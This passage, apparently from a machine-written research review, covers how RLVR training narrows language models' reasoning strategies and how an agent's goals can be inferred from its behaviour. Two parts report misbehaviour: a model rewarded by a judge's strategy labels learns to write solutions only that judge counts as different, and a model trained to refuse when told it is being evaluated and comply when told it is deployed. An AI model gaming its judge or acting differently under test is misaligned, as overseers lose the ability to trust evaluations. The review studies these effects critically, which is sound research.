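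The drops are consistent but small. In a larger sample of 10,000 pairs, entropy was lower after RLVR in at least 95% of pairs for every model, but the average drop was only 0.006 nats for Qwen3-8B and 0.035 for Qwen2.5-32B. One reason the drops are small is that CPE averages log-probabilities over tokens. If one continuation has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token and the other −1, CPE treats the choice between them as 62 to 38, although over 20 tokens, the length the researchers used, the first is about 22,000 times as likely as the second. CPE therefore shows the direction of a change better than its practical size. Saha and colleagues report that their conclusions stay the same when they add up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them.

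### Sampling from the same partial solutions

A model's preference between two given continuations does not show what it writes when sampling freely, so Saha and colleagues had the distilled and RLVR versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B continue each of 200 partial solutions 128 times. GPT-oss-120b then grouped the continuations by meaning. The table gives the average change from the distilled version to the RLVR version.

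| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of continuations in the largest group | +3.3 points | +7.0 points |
| Entropy over the groups | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Number of groups | −2.25 | −7.97 |

All six confidence intervals exclude zero. If the entropies are in nats, the effective number of different continuations fell by about 16% for Qwen3-8B and 35% for Gemma-3-12B.

This result agrees with the preference test and is easier to relate to what a user would see. But the continuations did not have to be correct, so some of the missing groups may be mistakes that the model no longer makes.

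### Lost errors and lost routes in mazes

Researchers can separate wording from strategy in mazes because a program can check every move. Saha and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 30,000 maze solutions from a solver program, then applied RLVR with another 12,000 mazes. They tested the model before and after RLVR on 500 mazes under three sampling rules.

| Sampling rule | Solved before RLVR | Solved after RLVR |
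|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| Moves into walls blocked | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| One move on the shortest path blocked | 3.8% | 4.6% |

Blocking moves into walls, the most obvious errors, raised the earlier version's success rate about eightfold but the RLVR version's only threefold, which suggests that RLVR had already taught the model to avoid many walls. With those moves blocked, the RLVR version solved far fewer mazes than the earlier one, so RLVR must also have made the model worse at choosing among legal moves. Saha and colleagues take this as a sign that RLVR suppressed valid routes along with invalid ones.

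A model that moves almost at random can reach the exit if hitting a wall no longer ends its attempt, so the 62.6% may partly reflect wandering rather than knowledge of several routes.

The third rule is meant to test whether a model can find another route. It forces the model off the shortest path once, after which the model can turn back or take a route averaging 3.4 steps longer. Success fell by 50% before RLVR and by 65% after it. Because so few mazes were solved, these percentages have standard errors of roughly 14 and 8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

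Although the model's choice of routes narrowed, its average probability of turning back at dead ends rose from 0.7% to 15.4%. Saha and colleagues also tested recovery from mistakes in mathematics by inserting an irrelevant step from another problem into a partial solution. In all four families, the share of solutions that stayed correct was 4 to 29 percentage points higher for the RLVR model.

### How much strategy diversity training removes

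Two studies counted strategies in complete solutions before and after RLVR. Yu and colleagues report strategy retention, the effective number of strategies after training divided by the effective number before. If the effective number falls from 2.0 to 1.8, retention is 90%. The table gives their results for six RLVR methods and the share of MATH500 problems each model solved within 64 attempts.

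| Method | Retention, 3B | Pass@64, 3B | Retention, 7B | Pass@64, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 94.2% | 93.0% | 89.6% | 93.0% |
| DAPO | 91.1% | 91.2% | 88.8% | 92.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 96.0% | 93.2% | 93.5% | not reported |
| KL-Cov | 94.8% | 93.6% | 92.3% | 94.0% |
| EP-GRPO | 99.9% | 93.2% | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| GTPO | 83.7% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 89.6% |

All twelve models had losses, ranging from 0.1% to 16.3%. Lee and colleagues found a larger loss for GRPO at 3 billion parameters, where cov@16 fell by 22%. At 7 billion, cov@16 fell by 10%, from 1.956 to 1.761, about the same as the loss Yu and colleagues found for GRPO at that size.

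These percentages come from different estimators. Suppose a model uses two strategies equally often before training and in a ratio of 90 to 10 afterwards. The effective number falls from 2 to 1.38, a loss of 31%, but cov@16 falls only from 2.00 to 1.81, a loss of 9%, because a sample of 16 usually contains the rarer strategy. When a model loses only very rare strategies, cov@16 can fall more than the effective number. If a model uses two strategies 48% of the time each and four others 1% each, losing those four lowers the effective number by 18% and cov@16 by 23%.

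The number of correct solutions also affects measured retention. Lee and colleagues use 16 for every model, whereas Yu and colleagues do not report using equal numbers. Entropy estimates from a few solutions tend to be too low, and an untrained model usually has fewer correct solutions. Its strategy count would then be underestimated more than the trained model's, which would make retention look too high. Training could therefore have reduced strategy diversity even when measured retention is 99.9%.

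The two teams also selected problems differently. Lee and colleagues kept only problems with at least three workable approaches. Yu and colleagues describe no such filter for their 200 test problems. A model can't lose strategies on a problem with only one reasonable method. If half the problems were like this and the model lost 20% of its strategies on the rest, average retention would be 90%.

The studies also trained their models differently. Yu and colleagues went through 8,000 problems once, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Lee and colleagues trained for 100 steps of 128 problems each. When they continued to 200 steps, the 3-billion-parameter GRPO model's coverage fell further, to 1.45, so any figure for how much RLVR narrows a model depends on how long training runs.

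The findings on model size conflict. Lee and colleagues found a smaller loss in the larger model, but Yu and colleagues found that five of the six methods lost more strategies at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion. Each team ran each method only once at 7 billion, so neither result is strong evidence of how the loss changes with scale.

Yu and colleagues also found that methods with higher retention tended to have higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 at 3 billion parameters and 1.00 at 7 billion. They call the finding exploratory. The correlation at 3 billion depends mostly on GTPO and DAPO, since the other four methods differ by at most three problems out of 500, and the one at 7 billion is based on five models. Accuracy per attempt also affects pass@64, so the association does not show that retaining strategies caused the better results. Two of the researchers had previously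 developed EP-GRPO, the method with the highest retention at both sizes.

### Rewarding varied text and equations

If RLVR narrows a model, an obvious remedy is to add a reward for variety. Lee and colleagues tested two published methods of doing this. DQO rewards a group of answers when their embeddings point in different directions. DIVER gives each correct solution a bonus for differing from the model's other attempts at the problem. One version of DIVER measures the difference by phrase overlap, and the other by the share of the solution's equations that appear in no other attempt.

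Neither method kept more strategies than plain GRPO. Over three training runs at 3 billion parameters, average cov@16 was 1.71 for GRPO, 1.69 for DQO, 1.61 for DIVER with phrases and 1.75 for DIVER with equations. These differences are within the variation between runs. At 7 billion parameters, cov@16 was 1.76 for GRPO and between 1.51 and 1.57 for the three diversity rewards. The rewards may still have other benefits, since both versions of DIVER had slightly higher average accuracy than GRPO.

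DIVER did raise the scores it rewarded. Lee and colleagues examined where the increase came from by separating pairs of solutions that share an approach from pairs that do not. If a is the share of pairs with the same approach, the average distance between texts is

D = a × d_same + (1 − a) × d_diff,

where d_same and d_diff are the average distances within the two kinds of pair. The change between two checkpoints then splits exactly into three parts:

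ΔD = ā × Δd_same + (1 − ā) × Δd_diff + Δa × (d̄_same − d̄_diff),

where a bar marks the average of the two checkpoints. The last part is the contribution from a change in how many pairs share an approach.

Suppose a rises from 70% to 80%, d_same from 0.50 to 0.60 and d_diff from 0.60 to 0.65. The average distance rises from 0.53 to 0.61, so the model looks more diverse even though more of its solutions use the same approach. Of the 0.08 increase, the change in d_same contributes 0.075, the change in d_diff 0.0125 and the change in a −0.0075.

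In the real data, 80.6% of the increase in textual diversity between steps 25 and 100 came from greater distances between solutions with the same approach, so a wider range of approaches was not the main source. But these distances did not necessarily grow faster than those between solutions with different approaches. When a model uses few approaches, most pairs of solutions share one. If 80% of pairs did and all distances grew by the same amount, same-approach pairs would account for 80% of the increase.

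The equation version gives clearer evidence because it doesn't depend on how common each kind of pair is. Lee and colleagues compared sets of four solutions that all used one approach with sets that had two solutions from each of two approaches. The share of distinct equations rose sharply in the one-approach sets and stayed fairly stable in the two-approach sets. The model had learned to write the same approach with different equations.

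### Rewarding a judge's strategy labels

Lee and colleagues then tried to reward variety in strategy directly. During training, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B grouped the correct attempts at each problem by approach, and each solution in a group of n received a bonus of 1/√n. Eight correct solutions receive a total bonus of 2.8 if they all share an approach and 4 if they split evenly between two. One other version used a smoothed form of this bonus, and another used a bonus of 1/n.

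The researchers evaluated the results with both the training judge and GPT-5.2, which was not used in the reward. The table gives cov@16 for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Version | GPT-5.2 (held out) | Qwen3.5 (training judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Smoothed bonus | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 1.49 | 1.71 |

With the 1/√n bonus, coverage was 18% lower than the base model's when measured by the training judge and 38% lower when measured by GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 counted more strategies than the training judge in the base and GRPO models, but fewer in all three models trained on the judge's labels. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only the training judge labels as different.

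The reversal supports that explanation, but the reward had little effect even on the training judge's count of strategies. The three models scored between 1.66 and 1.79, about the same as GRPO without any bonus. Much of the result therefore comes from the reward failing to broaden the model's methods, in addition to any exploitation of the judge.

The researchers report one run for each bonus. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the three models were 0.21 to 0.28 below GRPO's three-run average, or two to three times the standard deviation between GRPO runs, so chance is unlikely to explain all three differences. It is less certain that GPT-5.2 judged these solutions accurately, because the human labels that support its judgments cover solutions from base models, and a model trained to influence one judge may write in ways that mislead another.

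### Methods that report more variety

Other teams report that rewarding variety works. Their results are more convincing if the evidence about strategy is independent of the signal used in training.

| Source | What training favours | Evidence | Independent of the training signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Correct solutions in small groups, as sorted by a larger model of the same family | People matched solutions to known human methods | Yes |
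| Orney and colleagues | Accurate sets with many strategies, as sorted by a language model | Number of strategy groups during training | No |
| Orney and colleagues | The same | Pass@k | Yes, but it does not count strategies |
| *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* | Correct solutions that a trained classifier considers different | Pass@k in mathematics | Yes, but it does not count strategies |
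| Fu and colleagues | Correct solutions with low probability | Groups formed by embeddings and checked against human labels | Yes |

Hu and colleagues multiply the usual training signal for an attempt by 1/f^α, where f is the number of attempts with the same strategy and α sets the strength of the effect. Suppose half the attempts at a problem are correct, so that the usual signal is +1 for a correct attempt and −1 for a failed one. With α = 1, a correct attempt with a unique strategy keeps its +1, while one with a strategy used in four attempts gets +0.25. Failed attempts are scaled the same way, so one with a unique strategy gets −1 and one with a strategy used in four attempts gets −0.25. The method therefore encourages a rare strategy more than a common one when it works, but also discourages it more when it fails.

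The resulting models did well when given many attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME problems, the average pass@k over budgets of up to 64 attempts was 0.160, compared with 0.116 for GRPO and 0.131 for the original model. Humans checked the strategies independently of the training judge, but they compared the trained model only with the original. On one geometry problem, the trained model found all five known methods and the original found two.

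The trained model's lead on four of the 20 problems is weak evidence. If training had made no difference, four differences would all favor the same model about one time in eight. Some of the gain could also come from higher accuracy. The results are therefore compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, who found that a judge-based reward did worse than GRPO. Testing Hu and colleagues' model against GRPO, with an outside judge and equal numbers of correct solutions, would show whether their version of the reward does better.

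Orney and colleagues' method, Poly-EPO, scores a set of answers by multiplying its average accuracy by the number of strategy groups divided by the number of answers. Four correct answers that all use one strategy score 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. If only two of the four answers are correct but the set contains three strategies, it scores 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Every answer in a set receives the set's score, so training can reinforce a failed attempt at an unusual strategy, whereas Hu and colleagues' formula would penalise it. Poly-EPO raised pass@k on mathematics tests by up to 20%, but this gain could come from better execution of the same strategies.

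*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* has the same limitation in mathematics, where its evidence is also pass@k.

The strongest evidence for a gain comes from Fu and colleagues, whose method adds effective entropy to GRPO. In practice, this gives extra weight to correct solutions that the model was unlikely to write. The encoder they used to count strategies played no part in training, so training could not teach the model to exploit its weaknesses. Two annotators, who did not know which model had written the solutions, labelled 600 pairs of solutions as using the same strategy or different ones, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.82. The researchers used some of the labels to set the distance at which two solutions count as different. On the remaining labels, the grouping had a precision of 88% and a recall of 84%.

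Eight correct solutions per problem fell into an average of 2.31 strategy groups for the model trained with GRPO and 2.68 for the model trained with effective entropy, a difference of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50). The difference was 0.31 with another encoder and 0.34 when the researchers matched solutions by length, so neither the choice of encoder nor longer answers can explain most of it.

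The reward is higher for any unlikely text, including an unusual wording of a common method, so the new model's wording may be more varied than that of the GRPO model. Because embeddings are sensitive to wording, the encoder could then count one strategy as several more often for the new model. Checking precision and recall separately for each model would test this. The confidence interval reflects the choice of problems, not the variation between training runs. Fu and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds, but they measured accuracy, not strategy, in the repeats.

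The result is also compatible with the losses that Lee and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found. Fu and colleagues compared their model with GRPO and did not count strategies before RLVR, so their method may have reduced the loss of strategies rather than added new ones. The extra variety made little difference to the number of problems solved on the same benchmark, MATH500, where pass@32 was 92.4% for GRPO and 92.6% with effective entropy.

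### Whether more strategies help to select an answer

Variety is more useful if it helps a program choose a correct answer from several attempts. Lee and colleagues tested whether it does without training, reusing the written plans from their pass@k comparison. Qwen3-4B had already reached a correct answer with each plan, and the sets of attempts differed only in how many plans they covered.

The researchers selected answers in two ways. Majority voting picks the most common final answer. Best-of-N uses a separate model to score every step and picks the solution whose weakest step has the highest score. The table shows how often each method picked a correct answer from 16 attempts.

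| Model and source of plans | Voting, one plan | Voting, four plans | Best-of-16, one plan | Best-of-16, four plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, plans from GPT-5.2 | 58.1% | 64.9% | 67.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, plans from GPT-5.2 | 45.0% | 57.4% | 46.5% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, plans from GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, its own plans | 67.4% | 69.8% | 74.6% | 75.8% |

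Covering four plans helped in every case, but the gains were much smaller when GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, and the best-of-16 gain was not statistically significant in that setting. The larger gains therefore depend partly on a stronger model suggesting approaches known to work.

Trying different plans helps because it spreads the risk of choosing a bad one. Suppose plan A succeeds in 80% of attempts at a problem and plan B never does. Choosing one plan at random and attempting it four times produces at least one correct answer about 50% of the time, because half the time the plan is B. Attempting each plan twice does so 96% of the time, although the average accuracy per attempt is 40% in both cases. Four attempts at A would succeed 99.8% of the time, so variety is most valuable when nobody knows in advance which plan will work.

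With majority voting, varying the plan helped more than adding attempts. Four attempts spread over four plans beat eight attempts at one plan for all three models, by 1.0 to 4.3 percentage points. For Llama, four attempts over four plans did about as well as sixteen attempts at one plan (45.6% and 45.0%). With pass@k, doubling the number of attempts had helped Qwen2.5-3B more than varying the plan. The results may differ because more attempts at a bad plan can add votes for the same wrong answer, whereas wrong answers don't lower pass@k.

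A model also has to be able to carry out the approaches it tries. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B to solve each problem by three approaches, and another to write one approach in three formats. On olympiad problems, the first model's answers were correct 67.6% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the second. The first model's advantage was 11.7 percentage points on problems where the original Qwen3-4B could use several approaches, but 3.5 points on 30 problems where only a stronger model could, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

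These gains are measured against a weak alternative. The two models scored 69.0% and 68.3% when asked for a single solution in the ordinary way. If those scores come from the same olympiad problems, writing three approaches did not improve on an ordinary answer, and most of the 12-point gap arose because the other model became less accurate when it wrote three formats.

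## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a goal

The text of a solution usually shows its method. A goal is harder to identify because it also concerns what the model would have done given other options.

### One booking, two goals

Suppose the travel assistant finds three flights to Rome.

| Flight | Price | Journey time | Rank by price | Rank by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €80 | 2 hours | 1 | 1 |
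| B | €120 | 2.5 hours | 3 | 2 |
| C | €100 | 3 hours | 2 | 3 |

Flight A is both the cheapest and the fastest, so an assistant that books it may want the lowest price or the shortest journey. A hundred runs that all end with A booked can't distinguish the two goals any better than one. If A sells out, an assistant that wants the lowest price will book C and one that wants the shortest journey will book B. The choice between B and C is diagnostic, meaning that the candidate goals lead to different actions.

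*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses the same pattern to show how a behavioural test can give false reassurance. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite option.

A diagnostic choice can only distinguish between goals that favour different options. Flight B costs €20 more than flight C and saves half an hour. An assistant that books B might ignore price, value time at more than €40 an hour, or avoid C's airline. Seeing what it books at other prices would narrow the range of possible goals.

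Variation between runs is also ambiguous. If the assistant books B in half its runs and C in the other half, it may be pursuing different goals in different runs. Or it may value time at exactly €40 an hour in every run and choose at random because B and C are equally good. One check is to present three diagnostic choices in each run. If the assistant pursues one of the two goals throughout a run, its three choices will all favour price or all favour time. If it chooses at random, only a quarter of the runs will be this consistent. However, a model can see its earlier choices in its context and may repeat the pattern even if its first choice was random.

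### Inferring a reward function

Researchers often describe a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step from a state s, through an action a, to a new state s′. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, where a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

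Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function. The inferred function may differ from the reward that developers used in training, because a model may have learned to pursue something else that earned the same reward.

The inference requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an agent's choices depend on its reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the three most common ones. In the first, the agent always takes a best action. In the second, Boltzmann rationality, it takes action a with probability

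P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(b)),

where Q(a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a and then acts optimally. The formula has the same form as temperature sampling, with β in place of 1/T, so better actions are more likely but mistakes happen. In the third, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even with the right behavioural model and unlimited data, many reward functions can fit an agent's behaviour. This is called partial identifiability. The simplest case is rescaling. Counting prices in cents instead of euros multiplies every reward by 100 but doesn't change which flight is best.

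Potential-based shaping is less obvious. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The new reward function adds γΦ for the state each step reaches and subtracts Φ for the state it leaves. Suppose reaching Rome is worth 10, the assistant travels via Milan, and γ is 0.9. Under the original reward function, the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If Φ is 5 for Milan and 0 everywhere else, reaching Milan now earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The second leg earns 10 − 5 = 5, which is worth 4.5 after discounting, so the total is still 9. Milan now appears to be a goal in itself, but the best trips are exactly the same.

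Moving reward between chance outcomes has no effect either, provided the average stays the same. If a ticket has an even chance of an upgrade, a reward of 10 with or without the upgrade is equivalent to a reward of 20 with it and 0 without it.

Skalse and Abate prove that shaping and this kind of redistribution are the only ambiguities for the second and third behavioural models, if the observer knows how random the agent's choices are. Behaviour then reveals how the agent ranks every policy in that environment. An agent that always acts optimally reveals less, because an observer sees only its best actions. If the assistant always books flight A, an observer cannot tell how it ranks B and C. A Boltzmann-rational assistant that wants low prices would occasionally book one of the other two, and would choose C more often than B.

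Mistakes are only informative in this way if the observer knows how the agent makes them. Otherwise, imperfect behaviour fits even more goals than perfect behaviour. An assistant that books C while A is available may prefer C's airline, or it may want the lowest price and have misread the list. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 result that inferring both the goal and the pattern of mistakes from the same behaviour always allows some unsatisfactory solutions. They also prove that slightly wrong assumptions about the discount factor, or about how the world responds to actions, can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

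*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers can usually guess an animal's basic drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, they may know neither its goals nor its beliefs. If the assistant books B instead of C, it may prefer speed, or it may want the lowest price and believe, from an outdated page, that B costs €90.

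Researchers have nevertheless used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the rewards implicit in models trained on human feedback. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that these reconstructions are ambiguous in the same way. It proposes a method that gives failures a special role, and reports more stable results. But a stable reconstruction may still be wrong, since many rewards can fit the model's behaviour and a method can keep picking the same incorrect one.

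In principle, well-chosen experiments could identify an agent's goal, but only if the environment is fully observable, the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list these conditions in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* and consider them unlikely to hold for agents based on language models.

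### Distances between reward functions

The plain numerical distance between two reward functions is a poor measure of how much two goals differ. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that it can be very large for two rewards that rank all policies identically, such as the same prices in euros and in cents. It can also be tiny for rewards that rank them in opposite orders, such as a very small reward and its negative.

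Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, to solve this problem. EPIC first removes the effect of shaping by converting each reward function to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen range of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

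If the assistant repeatedly faces the same choice of flights, the first stage just subtracts the average reward. The rewards below are the negative price in euros and the negative time in hours.

| Flight | Price reward | Minus average | Time reward | Minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −80 | 20 | −2 | 0.5 |
| B | −120 | −20 | −2.5 | 0 |
| C | −100 | 0 | −3 | −0.5 |

The correlation is 10/(√800 × √0.5) = 0.5, so the distance is also 0.5. Switching to cents doesn't change it.

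The distance depends on which flights the comparison includes. With only A and B, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. With only B and C, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1. Because the same two goals can count as identical or as opposites, researchers have to report the range of situations they compared.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that, unlike EPIC, also ignores the redistribution of reward between chance outcomes. It standardises both rewards, scales them to the same size and measures the distance between them. For the three flights, a common version also gives 0.5. A STARC distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

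If the EPIC distance between two goals is small, an agent that follows the best policy for one goal can lose only a limited amount by the other goal's standard. This holds even in new environments, provided the comparison covers the relevant steps. STARC sets upper and lower bounds on the worst loss by one goal's standard from any change of policy that the other goal favours. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC guarantees neither bound for this wider set of changes. Unlike EPIC, however, STARC requires knowledge of how the environment responds to actions.

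In principle, either distance could measure goal-level diversity when averaged over all pairs of runs. If five runs seek the lowest price and five the shortest journey, 25 of the 45 pairs have different goals. Each of those pairs has a distance of 0.5, so the average is 0.5 × 25/45 = 0.28. But this calculation requires knowing each run's reward function. If all ten runs book A, they could still have this mix of goals, with an average of 0.28, or they could all have the same goal, with an average of 0.

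EPIC and STARC work best for explicit reward functions, such as reward models, which are networks that score a model's outputs. Researchers can use a reward model to score any step, but a run of a travel assistant comes with no such function. Inferring one from its bookings would bring back the ambiguity. Two runs with identical bookings could appear to have different goals just because the inference algorithm had picked different reward functions that fit them.

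### Predicting behaviour in a new situation

Some of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. If the same action is best under two rewards in every situation the assistant will face, a user has little reason to care which one describes it. But Skalse and Abate prove that the ambiguity becomes serious if the environment's response to actions changes, even slightly. For every pattern of behaviour, some of the rewards that fit it are then at the maximum STARC distance from each other. One reason is that behaviour provides no evidence about outcomes that never occur. If no airline ever cancels a flight, the assistant's bookings fit any attitude to cancellations. This is a worst-case result, and an observer who can rule out strange reward functions will do better.

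Knowing an agent's goal does not always make its behaviour predictable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between two treatments to help as many patients as possible. It has correctly learned that the first treatment works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. It has also correctly learned how often each result occurs with high and with normal blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level.

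The AI's choice now depends on what it believes about cause and effect. Under one set of beliefs, the first treatment would work for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. Under another, the first would work for 80% and the second for 40%. Both sets of beliefs match the original data perfectly, so an observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. The medical AI is neither, but its past behaviour provides some information. The AI's own estimate of the second treatment's advantage in success rate must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, whereas without any data it could lie anywhere from −1 to 1.

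Observing an AI in several environments narrows such ranges. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, without learning how, the observer cannot rule anything out. The range also widens if the AI pursues a hidden goal, such as its own idea of health. If that idea agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases classified as healthy by the measure, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If the relationship between the two is unknown, the range returns to −1 to 1. All these results assume that the AI uses a consistent model of the world. The main ones also assume that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment and always chooses what it believes is best.

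### Models that recognise a test

A diagnostic choice is informative only if the model chooses the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers models that pick up cues about whether they are being tested. Such a model could pursue one objective when the cue is present and another when it is absent.

By the main theorem, a finite test cannot distinguish two objectives that produce the same behaviour throughout the test but different behaviour elsewhere. This is close to true by definition, so the argument's practical importance depends on whether models with such objectives exist.

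Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to write a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. With the original announcements, the model wrote the right label for every new prompt. With reworded announcements, only 459 of 2,880 answers had the right label, and two-thirds had no valid label. But the reworded evaluation announcements never produced "comply", so a tester who varied the wording of those announcements would have noticed that the model was brittle without discovering that it wrote "comply" when told it was deployed.

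The experiment shows that one model can combine both behaviours. Santos-Grueiro trained it to do so, however, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. Switching between two labels is also much simpler than switching between two goals.

A second result suggests that making tests harder to recognise is a partial remedy, because it makes their results more representative. If tests and ordinary use are equally likely, the probability of any behaviour can differ between them by at most √(2I), where I is the information in nats that the cues carry about which one the model is in. With 0.01 nats, the difference is at most about 14 percentage points.

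A single response set would not reveal this kind of switching, because all its answers come from the same prompt and the cue is either always present or always absent. A model could look for the lowest price in every test run and the shortest journey in every ordinary run, and neither set would show any goal-level diversity.

### Whether there is a fact to measure

The discussion so far has assumed that an agent has a goal to find. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no objective measurement can establish that it does. In their view, a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system, so it depends on both the system and the researcher's choice of model.

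They criticise, among others, a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system pursues a goal to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it optimises for that goal. The standard example is a mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze. If the maze contains no cheese, all paths are equally good, and a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that wanders at random. The measure gives both a score of zero. Similarly, a list of flights that all cost the same cannot show whether an assistant wants low prices.

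A deeper objection is that goals can be described at many levels of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An assistant that books cheap flights may want the lowest fare or the lowest total cost of the trip. A new test could separate these two descriptions, but researchers could always divide them further. This is a good argument against a single correct number of goals, but a weaker argument that there is nothing to measure. Whether the assistant books flight B or flight C when flight A sells out is a fact about the assistant, however its goal is described.

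Other researchers, including Bellot and colleagues, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in using goals to predict behaviour while leaving open what happens inside the system. For example, a bear hibernates as if it believes that cold weather makes food scarce, and describing it this way helps predict what bears will do as the climate changes. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that goals can be useful in this way, provided researchers state their assumptions.

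A third view is that goals are in a model's internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this too, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to identify each network's task from its raw weights, but their classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence against internal goals, since networks with very different weights can compute the same function. A model's activations, the values it computes while it runs, may be easier to interpret.

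In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found more positive evidence in activations. They define a goal as an internal state that forms before an action, can lead to different actions in different settings, and lasts while the model carries the action out. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B programming tasks with two to four listed steps, such as checking whether any words in a list are palindromes. The combined output of 122 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, encoded the next step. When they took this output from three tokens before the code for a step began and inserted it into a separate run, the model's description of the step was at least partly right more than 90% of the time. When they inserted the heads' output into a program in another language, it made the model carry out the step in up to 96% of cases, using different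 code.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the internal state changed what the model did. But the prompt had listed every step, so the encoding may only track which instruction comes next. Sen Sharma and colleagues also argue that the model keeps rereading its goal from the prompt instead of carrying it forward. Performance barely fell when the researchers blocked the 122 heads' access to the task, and fell sharply only when they blocked 250, so other heads must carry similar information.

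Arghal and colleagues study a gridworld agent using both the behavioural and internal approaches. They argue that behaviour alone can't distinguish an agent that lacks a goal from one that has the goal but can't reach it.

### What each view implies for counting goals

If attributing a goal to a system means only that a model with that goal fits the system, the number of goals depends on the list of candidates. An assistant that splits its bookings between B and C has two goals if the list contains "lowest price" and "shortest journey", but it may have only one if the list also contains "good value". Researchers can still count how many goals on a stated list fit the runs, but they should expect a different list to give a different number.

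If goals are useful predictors, the best number of goals is the one that predicts new choices most accurately. Suppose each run makes three diagnostic choices, and half the runs always favour price while the other half always favour time. An account with two equally likely goals gives each of these patterns a probability of 1/2. An account with one goal, indifferent between price and time, gives each a probability of 1/8, so the second goal improves the prediction by 2 bits per run. If the choices were random, the second goal would make the predictions worse. The best number of goals also depends on the situation, because distinguishing price from time doesn't improve any predictions while A is available.

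If goals are internal states, researchers could in theory identify the goal behind a run that books A, which would reduce the entropy formula's term for goals that the output leaves hidden. They would still have to decide how different two states must be to count as two goals. They would also need diagnostic choices to check their readings. For example, they could replace a supposed "price" state with a "time" state and see whether the assistant books B instead of C.

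## Experiments on which outcome a model pursues

To identify a model's goal, an experiment has to offer choices in which the candidate goals lead to different actions. Researchers have given agents no task, given them two conflicting objectives, and changed the environment while keeping the objective fixed. Most of them tested whether a model keeps to a goal, not how many goals it pursues across runs, so their results need some reworking before they can be used to measure goal-level diversity.

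### Agents left without a task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) gave six leading models of mid-2025 the prompt, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run had ten cycles. An agent could store notes between cycles and send messages to a human operator, but could not act on anything else.

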